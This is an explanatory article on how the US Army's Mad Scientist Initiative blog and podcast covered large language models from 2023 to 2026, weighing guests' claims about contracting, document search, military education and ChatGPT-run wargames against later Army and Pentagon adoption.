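# The US Army Mad Scientist Initiative's writing on generative AI and large language models

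## The Army's Mad Scientist blog and podcast, and when they took up language models

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a US Army programme that collects outside opinions about future war. The intelligence staff of the Army's training command runs it and publishes much of the material on the Mad Scientist Laboratory, a blog of numbered posts, and in an interview podcast, The Convergence. Guests have discussed autonomous weapons, wargame design, biotechnology and Chinese influence in Africa. Since May 2023 they have also discussed ChatGPT and other large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions and draft prose. The guests on this subject have included ChatGPT, serving officers and people who run companies that sell AI to the military.

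### Who runs it, and why

The initiative dates from 2015 at the latest. In August 2016 a group met at Georgetown University to discuss the security environment of 2050, the second year of such meetings there, according to MilitarySpot's *Mad Scientists Consider Security Environment 2050*. A month earlier the U.S. Army (2016) had counted three major events so far. General David Perkins, then head of the US Army Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), told the Georgetown group to describe the future, not predict it. By describing he meant understanding which variables are changing, without "hardwiring" a solution. Much of the later writing on language models takes a similar approach, with guests describing what a system could do for the Army, but only some reporting what it did.

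The initiative belongs to the command's G-2, the Army's label for the intelligence staff of a headquarters. Its author page at Small Wars Journal is named *U.S. Army TRADOC G2 Mad Scientist Initiative*. A training command needs an intelligence staff because its instructors and doctrine writers prepare soldiers for a particular picture of the operational environment, the Army's term for the conditions, threats and trends in which its forces will have to operate. According to *Army Mad Scientist continues in its goal to assess and analyze the operational environment* (Melling, 2024), Lee Grubbs directed the initiative in late 2024 and Ian Sullivan headed TRADOC's intelligence staff.

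In an article that MilitarySpot carried, Matt Santaspirt, who has co-hosted the podcast, argued for seeking outside views. He complained that the Army "always talks to itself" and wanted the team to break out of the echo chamber. The Association of the United States Army's *The Mad Scientist Initiative* (2016) made a similar case in terms of modernisation, presenting the conferences as a way to bring many stakeholders' views on threats and technology into the Army's planning. In its own assessment as sponsor, the U.S. Army (2018) credited the previous year's three conferences and two crowdsourcing exercises with informing its investments in science and technology and helping to develop a strategy for robotics and autonomy.

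AI was a main subject well before ChatGPT. One of the 2017 conferences that TRADOC held with the Georgia Tech Research Institute produced the view that humans teamed with AI would give commanders the best support on a future battlefield. The staff had been asking about AI for more than five years when language models reached the public, and the early ChatGPT episodes link to many older AI posts.

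### How a piece gets onto the blog

The Army's 2016 description of the initiative mentions conferences, a monthly speaker series and an online community, but no blog; the 2018 description includes one. The podcast, Army Mad Scientist's *The Convergence*, started on 15 January 2020 with the foreign policy writer Sean McFate. Army Mad Scientist says the podcast's purpose is to explore trends that disrupt the operational environment and to gather diverse opinions on the character of warfare.

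A guest post opens with an Editor's Note in brackets, where the staff introduce the writer and summarise the argument, and the guest's text follows. Each podcast episode also gets a blog post, so many pieces have two numbers. Army Mad Scientist's *Hey, ChatGPT, Help Me Win This Contract!* (2023), for example, is podcast episode 76 and blog post 443. An episode's written notes contain an Editor's Note, a biography of the guest and bullet points that the staff call "key insights". These bullets condense about half an hour of talk, so a flat statement in them may have been a more careful answer in the conversation.

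The Editor's Notes also express the staff's opinions. In June 2025, the staff introduced an episode featuring two leaders of In-Q-Tel, a not-for-profit company that invests in technology for the US government, by telling regular readers that they already understood the "transformative potential" of LLMs. Any enthusiasm in these bracketed notes is the staff's, and the guest may not share it.

Contests bring in people the staff don't already know, and they accept fiction as well as analysis. Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Gomez won one with a short story, which the podcast then ran as an audiobook with an interview. Andrew Olson, a wargaming analyst, sent an entry on civilian harm to a 2024 call for wargamers and appeared on the podcast that September. Melling also described a plan for 2025 in which entries to a writing contest on great-power conflict would feed into an autumn conference. Some contributors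 receive the honorary title "proclaimed Mad Scientist". The title appears in several of the notes on language models, but it is not evidence for a contributor's claims.

The 2023 notes end with a disclaimer that the views in the post "do not necessarily reflect" those of the Department of Defense, the Army, TRADOC or Army Futures Command, the separate headquarters that then handled modernisation. A reader therefore cannot cite a post as Army policy, or as the Army's approval of a product that a guest recommends. The disclaimer also applies to guests in uniform, such as Lieutenant Colonel Robert Solano, who commanded a government contract-management office at a Boeing site and discussed ChatGPT on episode 76. It does not mean that anyone checked the guest's facts, so a post's credibility depends on what the guest did, measured or saw.

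### From TRADOC to T2COM

TRADOC no longer exists. It held its closing ceremony at Fort Eustis, Virginia, on 26 September 2025 (Borgeson, 2025, *Turning the page*), though *TRADOC Inactivation Ceremony* (Chavez, 2025) gives 2 October as the official closing date. That day, the Army activated TRADOC's successor, the US Army Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), at a ceremony in Austin, Texas. *Transformation and Training Command activated* (Borgeson, 2025) describes T2COM as a single headquarters over recruiting, training and combat development.

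The initiative moved with its parent organisation, and its staff now belong to the T2COM G-2. The blog's web address still contained TRADOC's name in December 2024 but now contains T2COM's. Small Wars Journal's *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026) gave the new address that April. The dates of older posts matter because a guest who urged TRADOC to adopt a tool in early 2025 was addressing an organisation that the Army has since replaced.

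The blog is still active. On 17 September 2026 it ran post 592, *Sabotage as a Service* (Chauhan, 2026), about Russia's use of messaging apps to recruit one-off saboteurs in Europe. The post has nothing to do with language models, but it shows that a byline on the blog may not name the writer. Kunal Chauhan is named at the top because Chauhan put the piece online. According to the Editor's Note, Dorsel "Flip" Boyer wrote it. The note welcomes Boyer as a "guest blogger", although he works in the same office, as an analyst on the T2COM intelligence staff.

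### How a language model writes, and why it makes things up

An LLM produces text one piece at a time. It takes in everything written so far and gives a probability to each of the many thousands of words and word fragments in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "the battalion will cross the line of", nearly all the probability may fall on "departure". After "the nearest bridge that can carry a tank is at", it may spread over dozens of place names, and the software will still pick one. This randomness is why the same question can get two different answers. A chatbot can use earlier parts of a conversation because the software feeds them back in as part of the text to continue.

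A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no source, and a language model produces it by the same procedure as a true one. When the training text repeats a fact many times, the likely continuation is usually correct. When the fact is rare, recent or missing, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a realistic regulation number can get a high probability whether or not the regulation exists. Developers can train a model to output "I don't know" more often, but the basic procedure never checks a sentence against the world. Army Mad Scientist left this out of its notes to the Solano episode, which explained LLMs as programs that take in a large body of data "from which they can derive meaning and draw conclusions". That description would lead a newcomer to expect much more reliability than ChatGPT had in 2023.

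With retrieval, software searches a chosen set of documents, such as the current field manuals, before the model answers, and gives the model the passages that best match the question. The model can then base its answer on those passages. Staff can update the documents without retraining the model, and the system can show the passages so that readers can check them. The answer can still be wrong, because the search may miss the right passage or return an outdated one, and the model may misread what it gets or add to it. Retrieval also makes the date of a piece important, because the ordinary ChatGPT of early May 2023 answered from its training alone, while many products in 2026 search before they answer.

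### The ChatGPT episodes of 2023 and what followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The initiative's first piece devoted to it seems to be the Solano episode of 4 May 2023. An archived index of the blog's old addresses, on a server at UCSB, has no title from the preceding winter that names ChatGPT or language models. The titles from those months cover subjects such as small nuclear threats, the space domain and non-kinetic war. The podcast's February and March guests discussed process mining, the law of armed conflict, Army modernisation and the Pacific. One of them, or one of the winter's bloggers, may have mentioned ChatGPT in passing, so May 2023 is a safer date for the first full treatment than for the first mention.

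Nine episodes of Army Mad Scientist's podcast *The Convergence* are dated between 4 May and 31 August 2023, and five of them dealt with language models. The table lists those five and the main later pieces.

| Date | Number | Guest and subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | Episode 76, post 443 | Robert Solano on ChatGPT in defence contracting |
| 18 May 2023 | Episode 77, post 445 | An interview with ChatGPT |
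| 13 July 2023 | Episode 81, post 453 | Keith Brawner and Bill Swartout on research at a military-sponsored university institute |
| 27 July 2023 | Episode 82, post 455 | Joe Buffamante on an AI "study buddy" at the Army War College |
| 31 August 2023 | Episode 84, post 459 | Billy Barry on the same project |
| 20 February 2025 | Episode 110 | Ben Van Roo on generative AI and military data |
| 27 March 2025 | Episode 112 | Billy Barry on a wargame that runs on ChatGPT |
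| 31 July 2025 | Episode 114 | Jonathan Pan on AI for planning and decisions |
| 8 October 2026 | Post 595 | James Giordano and Elise Annett on AI in command and control |

The February and March 2025 dates come from the podcast's episode list, where Army Mad Scientist also notes that Van Roo had recently written for the blog about generative AI at TRADOC. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images or other content.

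These pieces share a format but offer different kinds of evidence. Buffamante, a Marine officer studying at the War College, described using a language model on his own coursework. Such a report is based on a real task, but usually on only one user, who chose to try the tool and may have wanted it to work. Solano has firsthand experience of contracting, but the notes to his episode mostly describe what ChatGPT could do for contractors and contracting officers. His experience is stronger evidence for his description of contracting work than for his forecast of how much ChatGPT would help.

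Pan, who co-founded and runs Exia Labs, described how AI could speed up the Army's formal planning process. His company's products include a decision-support tool for Army brigades. As a vendor, he may know the technology better than any other guest, but he also profits if listeners are persuaded. His account is more useful for understanding how a product works than for judging how much better it is than the staff officers it would help.

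In Barry's 2025 episode, two experienced wargamers from the TRADOC G-2 play several scenarios of his game and comment on it. Reactions from anyone other than the designer are rare in this collection. Still, Barry was there to demonstrate the game, and both testers (one of them the same Flip Boyer) worked for the staff that publishes the podcast. Two players can find faults in a game and say whether they would use it again, but they can't establish how often its answers are wrong.

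The interview in Army Mad Scientist's *Chatty Cathy, Open the Pod Bay Doors* needs different handling because the guest was ChatGPT, answering questions about future war. Its replies are decent evidence of how fluent ChatGPT was in the spring of 2023 and how it tended to answer, but they are not evidence about the weapons and adversaries they describe.

*The Evolution of the Loop*, which Chauhan (2026) posted in October 2026 for Giordano and Annett, is a conceptual essay. Giordano and Annett propose a new framework for command when AI systems take part in decisions made within seconds or fractions of a second. The essay covers military AI in general, including drones, and language models are at most one part of that. Readers can judge the proposal by its reasoning and the battlefield reports it cites, but no headquarters is yet known to have used it.

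## Drafting, searching and analysing documents with language models

### Contract paperwork

In May 2023 Robert Solano, the first guest to discuss language models on the podcast The Convergence, wanted to use ChatGPT for defence procurement paperwork. His office at Boeing in Mesa, Arizona, was part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which has more than 11,000 people checking that contractors build equipment to standard, on time and at the agreed cost. *Hey, ChatGPT, Help Me Win This Contract! with LTC Robert Solano* (2023) describes him as an Army aviator and engineer with 19 years' experience. He had also worked at the software company Palantir and at the Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, so he knew both people who build such software and people who buy it.

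In the kind of purchase Solano discussed, the government issues a request for proposals, companies submit them, and officials score them against each other. The request often includes a performance work statement, which describes the results the government wants and leaves the method largely to the bidder. Solano thought a language model could explain policy or legal wording to a newcomer, summarise a long document, and do some of contracting officers' routine writing. It could also draft a proposal with the right format and tone. The user would supply the government's text and some facts about the company, then correct the draft.

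Solano expected small companies to gain the most. A large contractor can keep a staff of proposal writers, while a machine shop with thirty employees may skip a job it could do well because the bid would take the owner weeks. Using ChatGPT took no technical skill, so it could make bidding easier and bring in firms that don't usually sell to the military. According to the episode notes, small firms' productivity could improve "exponentially", but the notes give no figure.

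He also worried about an "arms race" in which the company with the best model crowds out the rest, leaving small firms no better off than before. Both outcomes could happen in turn, because a small firm gains most while its rivals still write by hand and loses that advantage once everyone has the same tool. By then officials would have more proposals to read and could infer less about a bidder from good writing.

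It isn't clear how much of this Solano had tried. The notes don't describe him drafting a proposal or reviewing a bid with ChatGPT. They include "the questions for this podcast" among the things a model can write, which may hint that somebody had tested that. His agency does most of its work after the government awards a contract, so his job gave him more experience of carrying out contracts than of bidding for them.

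The main obstacle in the notes is cultural. In their introduction, the staff call for a flexible workforce that is willing to learn, and add that "Changing culture is hard". The notes leave out two practical problems. ChatGPT was then a public service, so an official who pasted a company's bid into it would have sent protected information to an outside firm. Bidders are also responsible for what they submit, and a draft written by a model can include an invented past contract or a delivery date they can't meet.

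### A library that answers questions

Ben Van Roo proposed letting any soldier ask plain-language questions about the library kept by TRADOC's intelligence staff and get answers written from its documents. He wrote a guest post on the subject for the blog, *Unlocking TRADOC's Potential with GenAI: Opportunities and Challenges*, and returned in February 2025 to discuss it on the podcast.

The staff listed what the system would take in. Their online library, the OE Data Integration Network, includes a guide to the world's military equipment and the Decisive Action Training Environment, a set of fictional countries for exercises. It also holds the 7-100 series of Army Techniques Publications, which describe how particular foreign armies fight, and the 7-100 series of Training Circulars, which describe the opposing force that units face in training. In The Convergence's *Generative AI* (2025),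 Van Roo's version of the library also includes intelligence reports, and the notes call the result a "digital subject matter expert".

Van Roo had a commercial interest in the proposal. He co-founded and ran Yurts, a company that sold generative AI systems to the Pentagon, after building national security teams at Primer, another AI company, and doing policy research at RAND. According to the episode notes, the government lacks what a large venture-backed company devoted to generative AI software can provide. In *Contractors’ Valentine’s Day Fling With ChatGPT*, Van Roo likewise told contractors that their "fling" with ChatGPT might be short and that a deeper relationship between the public sector and generative AI was coming. The notes describe no unit that had used a system like the one proposed and no measurement of its accuracy.

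An example shows what the system would have to get right. Suppose a lieutenant who is studying Chinese tactics types, "How far ahead of a Chinese battalion should I expect its scouts?" Suppose also that the correct passage, in the publication on Chinese tactics, puts them up to 15 kilometres ahead in open country and much closer in towns. (The distances are invented.)

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into short passages and computes a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each one. When a user asks a question, the software computes a similar list for it and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. On a secure network, it must also skip anything the user isn't allowed to see. Reading some of the staff's reports already requires a military identity card.

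The search is the first step where the answer can go wrong. The closest match may be a passage about scouts in the training circulars, because the wording is almost the same, but that passage describes a composite enemy that the Army made up for exercises. The search may also return an old report. The intelligence staff produced weekly "running estimates" on the war in Ukraine and, from January 2024, monthly ones on the wider operational environment, according to The Convergence's *The OSINT Odyssey* (2024). A search by meaning ignores dates, so it can rank a superseded estimate above the one that corrected it. Developers can label every passage with its date, its country and whether the enemy is real, and then filter the search by those labels, but somebody has to keep them accurate.

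The software then gives the model the question, the best few passages and an instruction to answer only from them. A good answer would be "up to 15 kilometres in open country, much closer in towns", with a citation to the paragraph. The model may instead write "expect scouts 15 kilometres ahead", which turns a maximum into a prediction and drops the exception for towns. It may also take a distance from a neighbouring passage about a brigade, or add a plausible but unsupported sentence about drones.

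If the model misstates the right passage, the lieutenant can open the reference and see the mistake. A search that finds the wrong passage is harder to notice, because the reference is real and supports the answer. To catch the error, the lieutenant would have to know that the circular describes a training enemy, and people who know the library that well have less need to ask the model.

### Would it speed up decisions?

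Van Roo also argued that generative AI could help speed up the OODA loop during an operation. This is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force officer John Boyd described. The episode notes extend the claim to the intelligence cycle, in which a staff sets questions, collects information, processes and analyses it, and passes on the results. They also extend it to the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it.

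A language model can mostly speed up the parts of these cycles that consist of reading and writing.

| Step | Text work a model could speed up | What the step still waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Observe (collect) | Translating and sorting written reports | A drone, satellite or patrol that can see the place |
| Orient (process and analyse) | Summarising reports, comparing them, finding background | Someone to check sources and settle contradictions |
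| Decide | Drafting options and orders | A commander with the authority to choose, and sometimes a lawyer |
| Act | Putting orders into the right format | Troops, vehicles, ammunition and weather |

The time this saves depends on how much of the cycle is spent reading and writing. If reading and writing take two hours of a ten-hour cycle, a model that makes them ten times faster cuts those two hours to twelve minutes and the whole cycle to 8.2 hours, a saving of 18 percent. If they take eight hours, the same model cuts the cycle to 2.8 hours. These numbers are hypothetical, but they suggest that Van Roo's claim is much stronger for a headquarters with many reports to process than for a crew waiting for a drone to arrive.

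Checking also takes time. Before the intelligence staff published a running estimate, they compared it with the corresponding classified products. A model could draft the estimate faster, but the staff would still have to check it against those products, which might take longer if the draft contained claims the analysts didn't recognise.

Some planning work also looks like a text task but depends on maps and arithmetic. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, examined a generative AI system called Donovan and found it lacking in computational and geospatial reasoning. A plan that puts supplies in the wrong place is of little use, however quickly the staff gets it. Blair Wilcox has also been a guest on the podcast, so the disagreement is among people the initiative has invited.

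Van Roo thought generative AI was most useful when plugged into existing systems and processes. Wilcox and Pfaff disagreed, arguing that simply speeding up old processes would waste the technology and that the Army should use wargames and experiments in its schools to work out what it needs. Van Roo's advice seems sensible for a document library, since soldiers already look things up and the system would shorten the search. It is less convincing for planning, where a headquarters that can get twenty draft plans in a minute may need a different way of choosing among them.

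### What the Army and the Pentagon have used since

The Army and the Pentagon have since put several such systems into use. There is no evidence that the blog or the podcast led to any of them, but the systems give some idea of how sound the guests' proposals were.

CamoGPT, the Army's own chatbot, was already running when Van Roo recorded his episode. The Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, where Solano had once worked, began developing it in the autumn of 2023 and first deployed it in the spring of 2024. It had 75,000 users by August 2025, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*. Its team consisted of three service members, four contracted developers and a contracted technical lead. They hosted open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training their own. CamoGPT was still a prototype and had no internet access, but it worked on both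 the military's unclassified and secret networks.

A handful of people had put a usable chatbot on a classified network with free models, which complicates Van Roo's argument that government needs a venture-backed supplier. But Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, told Comanse that a model made for the Army would be much better at handling Army acronyms and basing its recommendations on doctrine. The team wanted to develop one, which is a much bigger job than hosting an existing model.

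Contracting staff have also started using language models. Army Contracting Command told its workforce to find uses for CamoGPT and ran an "AI Innovation Challenge" that drew hundreds of participants, according to the U.S. Army's *Catalyzing Change*. The command's staff first had to clear cybersecurity rules, a step the notes to Solano's episode do not mention. Jewell (2026), in *AI in Contracting*, recommended LLMs for producing the many documents in a contract file and wrote of "excitement (and fear)" about adding AI to the job. Both accounts support Solano's view that the technology suits contracting offices, but testing his prediction about small businesses would require figures on who bids and who wins.

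The biggest change came from the Pentagon, which in December 2025 launched GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform that began with Google's Gemini for Government. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) recounted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested uses from drafting correspondence to analysing drone footage. ChatGPT was added on 31 August 2026, more than three years after Solano's episode. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the launch followed months of security testing. The military version can handle controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but still needs protection. A defence official recommended Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for work with text, according to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026).

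Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly:

- The platform had 80,000 users at its launch and 1.5 million daily users by mid-June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.
- Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave the figure for the start of July.
- In late September Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the highest count so far.
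- That same week Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, counted the heavier users separately.

These counts cover the whole department, not just the Army, and combine daily and weekly use. They don't measure the quality of the answers. They fit Van Roo's February 2025 forecast that large organisations would focus on bringing generative AI into everyday production over the next two to three years. However, the models came from very large companies, not from start-ups like his.

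The closest thing to a test of Van Roo's library is the work of the Army's doctrine writers. The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, has trained all its writers to use approved AI tools and plans to have one expert user in each division. The directorate built one tool that searches hundreds of texts for historical examples to illustrate a point of doctrine. That search could once take days, according to *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026). The directorate's head, Richard Creed, said that access to the data was the "foundational measure" of whether such tools were useful, which supports Van Roo's emphasis on connecting a model to the Army's documents.

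Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, also uses AI to compare documents. He takes ten, twenty or thirty reports, asks what they have in common, and then searches the manuals for matching ideas, as he explained in Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*. The directorate started with CamoGPT and has moved to the commercial models on GenAI.mil. When the writers wanted more material for one idea, the tool produced three paragraphs and they kept one sentence, which McMahan called "really powerful and useful". He told Stenson that AI should get doctrine to soldiers sooner, even if it saves time only "at the margins".

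The writers have seen errors like those in the lieutenant's example. In one case, somebody used AI to write a question for a doctrine test, and the question was based on an outdated manual. The most common hallucination they see is an invented source, such as a 1994 article in the journal *Military Review* attributed to a Colonel Jones who never wrote one. Creed requires humans to review every line a model produces.

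The directorate's account is better evidence than the podcast notes because it comes from people who describe particular tasks and mistakes, although they give no error rate. But these people are experts, and the one who made the test noticed the outdated question only because they knew the subject. Van Roo's system was for soldiers without that knowledge, so the directorate's success with AI is weak evidence of how safely a new lieutenant could use it.

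The Army is also experimenting with language models for planning, where Van Roo's claim about speed matters most. COA-GPT, a research system from the Army Research Laboratory, generates and compares courses of action, the Army's term for alternative plans. The laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise held at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The aim is to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds", according to the laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Planners can show the system what they intend by drawing on a shared map, which may reduce misunderstandings that come from describing terrain in words but doesn't by itself fix the weak spatial reasoning that Wilcox and Pfaff found in Donovan.

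Generative AI may be able to draft a plan in seconds, but staff would still have to check its routes, fuel and timings, and a commander would still have to choose a plan. The Army Research Laboratory published its account on 24 July, five days before the exercise ended, and gave no measured planning times. Its researchers still want to find out how generative AI changes planning staff's jobs and which skills planners will need.

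## Language models in military education, training and wargames

### The study buddy at the Army War College

Lieutenant Colonel Joe Buffamante, a Marine armour officer who had commanded units in Iraq and Afghanistan, tested whether an AI system improved his coursework at the Army War College. He submitted three versions of each assignment, one produced by the system, one by himself and one by both together. His professors had agreed to this, which settled the question of academic honesty, at least for this trial, but they didn't know which version was which. They gave the joint work the best grades, according to The Convergence's *The AI Study Buddy at the Army War College* (2023).

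Buffamante ran the trial with Billy Barry, the college's professor of emerging technology, and used the system to help answer research questions from his courses. He found it inconvenient because he had to be in the same room as the machine. Users couldn't tell where its information came from, so they trusted it less. The system also worked from a fixed set of pre-screened documents and couldn't follow a live conversation. The episode notes don't describe a method for catching its errors.

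Blind grading makes this better evidence than most of what the podcast's guests have offered on language models. But Buffamante was only one student, and the notes don't include the number of assignments or the grades. He may also have spent longer on the joint work. A stronger test would give a dozen students equal time and randomly assign the method each one uses for each assignment.

It's also unclear how much the system resembled ChatGPT. The episode notes call it a large language model. Barry later identified the study buddy as TIM, short for "Technically Impossible Maneuver". In a 2024 article in War Room, the War College's online journal, Barry and Blair Wilcox described the college's AI adviser as a "hybrid" and said it was not a generative AI "answer machine". Buffamante's grades are therefore weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

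Barry, who had taught philosophy at West Point but had no military experience, later took a War College course with TIM's help. The Convergence's *Hybrid Intelligence* (2024) calls him a "super student". The developers had trained TIM on the readings for the first eleven lessons. At first Barry hid TIM behind a laptop, but by the third lesson the class demanded to see it, and some students called his advantage "unfair".

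In the sixth lesson, the instructor asked TIM for the day's three main points and got them in about five seconds. Two came from that day's discussion, so the system could now draw on a live conversation. While writing the points on the whiteboard, the instructor noticed that TIM had missed two principles and that another needed clarifying. The instructor still thought TIM was useful "even when it's wrong on a point or two", because criticising its answers is good practice for students.

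That works in a seminar led by someone who knows the material. Barry and Wilcox also wanted such an adviser for planners in large headquarters, and gave an example from a wargame for 23 two-star generals. A player asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective, and TIM answered about six hours. The article doesn't give the distance or speed, or mention anyone checking the calculation.

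In early 2026, four ordinary chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) passed the college's final oral exam without the core course materials, according to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* by Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026). Three faculty panels examined them in unscripted dialogue, the kind of exchange that the 2023 study buddy couldn't follow. Boyce and Nagl told the War Room (2026) podcast that the models got worse under pressure. Since the panels examined the models alone, their results don't show whether a human partner still adds as much as Buffamante did.

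### Grading the process and simulating the student

The Defense Department set up the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies in 1999 to borrow from the video game and film industries. Its chief technology officer, Bill Swartout, compared generative AI to the calculator in The Convergence's *Where Creativity Meets Combat* (2023). He expected students to use it for research and writing, and teachers to grade the whole process instead of just the final product.

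Under such a system, Buffamante would have handed in his questions, the machine's answers and a record of what he rejected. A student who caught an invented source would get credit for it, even if the finished essay looked no better than one by a student whose machine hadn't invented any. Instructors would have much more to read, though, and students could tidy up the record before handing it in.

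Keith Brawner, who manages the institute's work for the government and specialises in tutoring software, appeared on the same episode. According to the episode's notes, computers will tailor courses to each soldier and test them on simulated students first. A designer might, for example, have a program answer like a private who has never read a map, see where it gets stuck and rewrite the lesson. It would be difficult to get a language model to make a beginner's mistakes, because it has been trained on a great deal of text about map reading. A lesson that works on the model may therefore still confuse a real private.

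The institute had also found that people respond to virtual humans much as they do to real ones, but are more willing to tell them sensitive things. A virtual soldier could therefore be useful for practising a difficult conversation, but it could also collect sensitive information that the trainee would never have shared with an instructor.

By late 2025, the institute was working on training materials that produce new scenarios in near real time, according to USC ICT's *ICT Research Featured in Military.com on the Future of AI-Enabled Training* (2025). Army schools have taken up related ideas:

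- Instructors used AI tools to design Operation Sluss-Tiller, the final exercise of the Civil Affairs course, as they explained in an article for the Army's special warfare school, SWCS.
- The War College uses language models to write detailed scenarios for a wargame that supports its curriculum, according to War Room (2026).
- At Fort Leavenworth, student officers in a November 2025 exercise discussed and validated the enemy reactions that an AI system had produced, according to Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*.

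### Two wargames on ChatGPT

For an episode of The Convergence released in March 2025, Barry brought two games to TRADOC's headquarters. He had made them in the previous day or so, and nobody had played them before. Both ran on ChatGPT with the GPT-4 model. The players were Flip Boyer and Kate Kilgore, intelligence analysts who often take part in large military wargames. Kilgore always plays the red side, meaning the enemy. The session lasted about six hours.

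Their usual games are slow and expensive. The last one required five working days of training, and players in such games rarely get to ask an umpire why something happened. Barry's games came with about five pages of instructions. Kilgore thought the players understood what to do within two turns, partly because they could ask the game questions.

The first game, Flashpoint, was set in 2042. Boyer and Kilgore led a coalition of the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain and Taiwan against a Chinese campaign to annex Taiwan. Barry reused the name TIM, which here stood for "totalitarian integrated military", for the enemy. The players had an AI assistant called Maria. The name recalls Maria-Bot, the AI that Barry was co-teaching with in *Army War College professor incorporates AI into teaching strategic leaders* (Goulette, 2022).

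Each turn, the screen showed a description of the situation, tables of scores and several options with their chances of success. The players could choose an option or type their own move. They once typed a request to reinforce the area around Taiwan without escalating further, while using diplomacy to offer China a way out and weaken its hard-liners. They won, and tried to leave China economically stable because they expected its collapse to cause another war later.

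In the first turn, the players attacked China's naval and amphibious forces because the opening text described a war that had already begun and a Pacific that was burning. The game then treated them as having fired the first shot. When they asked why, the model replied that the two sides hadn't yet fought each other directly. Kilgore liked this because real opponents also see the same facts differently. But the same model was playing China and judging the moves, so the players couldn't tell whether this was a realistic misperception or an inconsistency.

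In the second game, Ascendancy, AI systems were trying to subjugate humanity. Kilgore did most of the playing and started with odds of about 60 to 40 against her. The rules allowed one action per turn. After two weak turns, she asked for an operation that would do two things at once and received one, along with a warning about how TIM might respond. She then asked for ways to lower the risk.

One of these operations had a stated 75 to 85 percent chance of success. Kilgore rolled what should have been a success, but the system called it a failure because it counted only rolls from 75 to 85 as successes. On a hundred-sided die, that cut the chance of success from roughly 80 percent to 11 percent. Kilgore noticed the error, had the system recheck the result and replaced the dice rule. A player who knew less about probability might have accepted the failure and drawn the wrong lesson about the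 operation.

Both players praised the game. Kilgore liked seeing the reasons for a ruling, which umpires usually discuss among themselves, and thought the written record would help players recall why they made a decision. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reported that service members facing an AI-controlled enemy in a separate tournament would also get a language model tool for reviewing their games afterwards. Boyer, a retired senior sergeant, thought Barry's game could prepare sergeants for staff jobs, since many already know how to use a chatbot.

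Boyer's main criticism was that the players only stated their intent and the software wrote the plan, like "a very good S3", the officer in charge of operations. A staff wargame partly tests whether officers can turn their commander's intent into a plan themselves. Boyer suggested that staff write their plan outside the game and then enter it. For training, this criticism seems more important than any of the praise, because a staff that lets the game write its plans doesn't practise writing them.

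Kilgore was concerned that players could impose rules on the system. She wondered whether it would have given her an option for total victory in one turn, but thought asking would be dishonest. She also said the system tried to "find a way for your ideas to be successful". That makes the game enjoyable, but an enemy commander would try to make those ideas fail.

### Deterministic constraint processing

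Barry attributed the games' consistency to what he calls deterministic constraint processing, or DCP. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. ChatGPT normally doesn't, because it picks words partly at random. Barry argued that this randomness makes generative AI drift from the user's question and the rules of a game, so its results are never "valid and reliable".

Symbolic AI, an older kind, follows explicit rules such as "a ship without fuel cannot move". According to Barry, DCP makes a model like GPT-4 behave as if it combined the two kinds, by confining it to a set of rules and a point of view. He gave an example from the end of the first game. When the players asked which turn a historian would see as decisive, the answer was the diplomatic and information move that led to China's surrender. When they asked for the strategic turning point, the answer was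 China's earlier loss of a capability it couldn't replace. Barry feared an error, but Boyer thought each answer was right for its question.

But ordinary ChatGPT also changes its answer when a user asks for a historian's view, and Barry didn't describe anything that would change how GPT-4 picks its words. Instructions to obey a rule become part of the text that the model continues. They usually make a violation less likely, but they don't rule it out. A developer who wants a rule to hold every time can put it in ordinary program code.

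Barry also said that generative AI forgets after 11 or 20 words, and he credited DCP with the game's ability to recall its first moves. But GPT-4 could take in thousands of words at once, and the record of a game was only about 2,500 words long, so ordinary ChatGPT could have processed the whole record without DCP.

Barry cited about 240,000 data points and more than 15,000 "falsification studies", but didn't explain on the podcast what they measured. The session couldn't test DCP, because the players tried each game only once and had no plain ChatGPT version for comparison. The closest comparison was Boyer's memory of using a GPT product to "skirt some homework", an experience that had led him to expect much more drift than he saw. Testing DCP properly would mean running the same moves through the game twenty times with it and twenty times without it, and counting how often the results differed.

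An umpire would also have to check the results against the rules, since a repeatable answer can be wrong. Suppose an operation succeeds on any roll from 1 to 80, and a player rolls 40. A deterministic program that wrongly requires "80 or higher" will report a failure every time. A language model that picks its words at random might report success in ninety runs out of a hundred. It would be less consistent but far more accurate, and the player could at least tell from the conflicting answers that something was wrong.

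Repeatability is still useful, because a fault that appears every time is easier to find and fix. But OpenAI could change the model Barry's game ran on, and he complained that the company was "degrading" GPT-4 while they played.

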